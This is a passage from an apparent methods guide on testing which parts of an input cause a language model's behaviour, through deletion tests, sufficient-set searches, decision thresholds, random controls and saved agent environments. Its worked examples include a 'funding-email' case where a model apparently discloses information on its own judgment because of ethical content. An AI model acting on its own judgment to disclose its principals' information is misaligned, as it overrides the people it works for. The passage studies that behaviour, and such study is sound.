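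The same test would make CHIVE's result about randomNum more precise. Renaming the inputs shows that their names were necessary for the error. An investigator could also delete everything in the program except the three-line function. If Gemma still gave the wrong range, those three lines would be enough to cause the error, and developers could look for the same error wherever a function has misleading names. If the error disappeared, something else in the program must have contributed.

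### What an investigator should record

A claim such as "the ethical content caused the disclosure" is hard to check without knowing how the investigator tested it. The next table shows a short record of the tests for the payment example, with approximate results for 100 runs of each input.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | A flag in more than half of the runs |
| Units | Four sentences, with the model's instructions always present |
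| Removal rule | Deletion |
| Runs | 100 for each input, with 88 flags for the full description and 12 for an empty one |
| Sufficient sets | {A} and {B, C}, with 73 flags each |
| Effect of removing each set | 27 flags remain in both cases |
| Search | All 16 subsets, so there are no other minimal sets |
| Evidence on the other side | Adding D to {A} lowers the flags from 73 to 27 |
| Random controls | No other single sentence exceeds 38 flags, but two of the other five pairs beat {B, C} |

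The investigator should choose the decision rule before seeing the results. In the funding-email table, if disclosure in more than half of the runs counts as the behaviour, the ethical content was the only single factor that was necessary. If the threshold were 60%, every single-factor change would appear to remove the behaviour, including the move to Sweden.

The record should include failed attempts as well as the final set, along with the results of fresh runs and of any second removal rule. If the search was not exhaustive, the record should also include how the investigator looked for alternative sets, because failing to find another set in 50 attempts does not show that none exists.

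The right random control depends on the test. A set of parts that preserves the decision is compared with other parts of the input of about the same length. An edit that removes a behaviour is compared with an equally large change to something that should not matter. In the funding case, the investigator could rewrite the company's product description. If that also halved the rate of disclosure, the result of editing the ethical content would be much weaker evidence that this content matters.

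For cases involving agents, investigators also need a copy of the files, tool outputs and settings from the original run. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed or used a service that no longer gives the same reply. Without that copy, another investigator can't tell whether a different result comes from the edit or from changes in the agent's environment.
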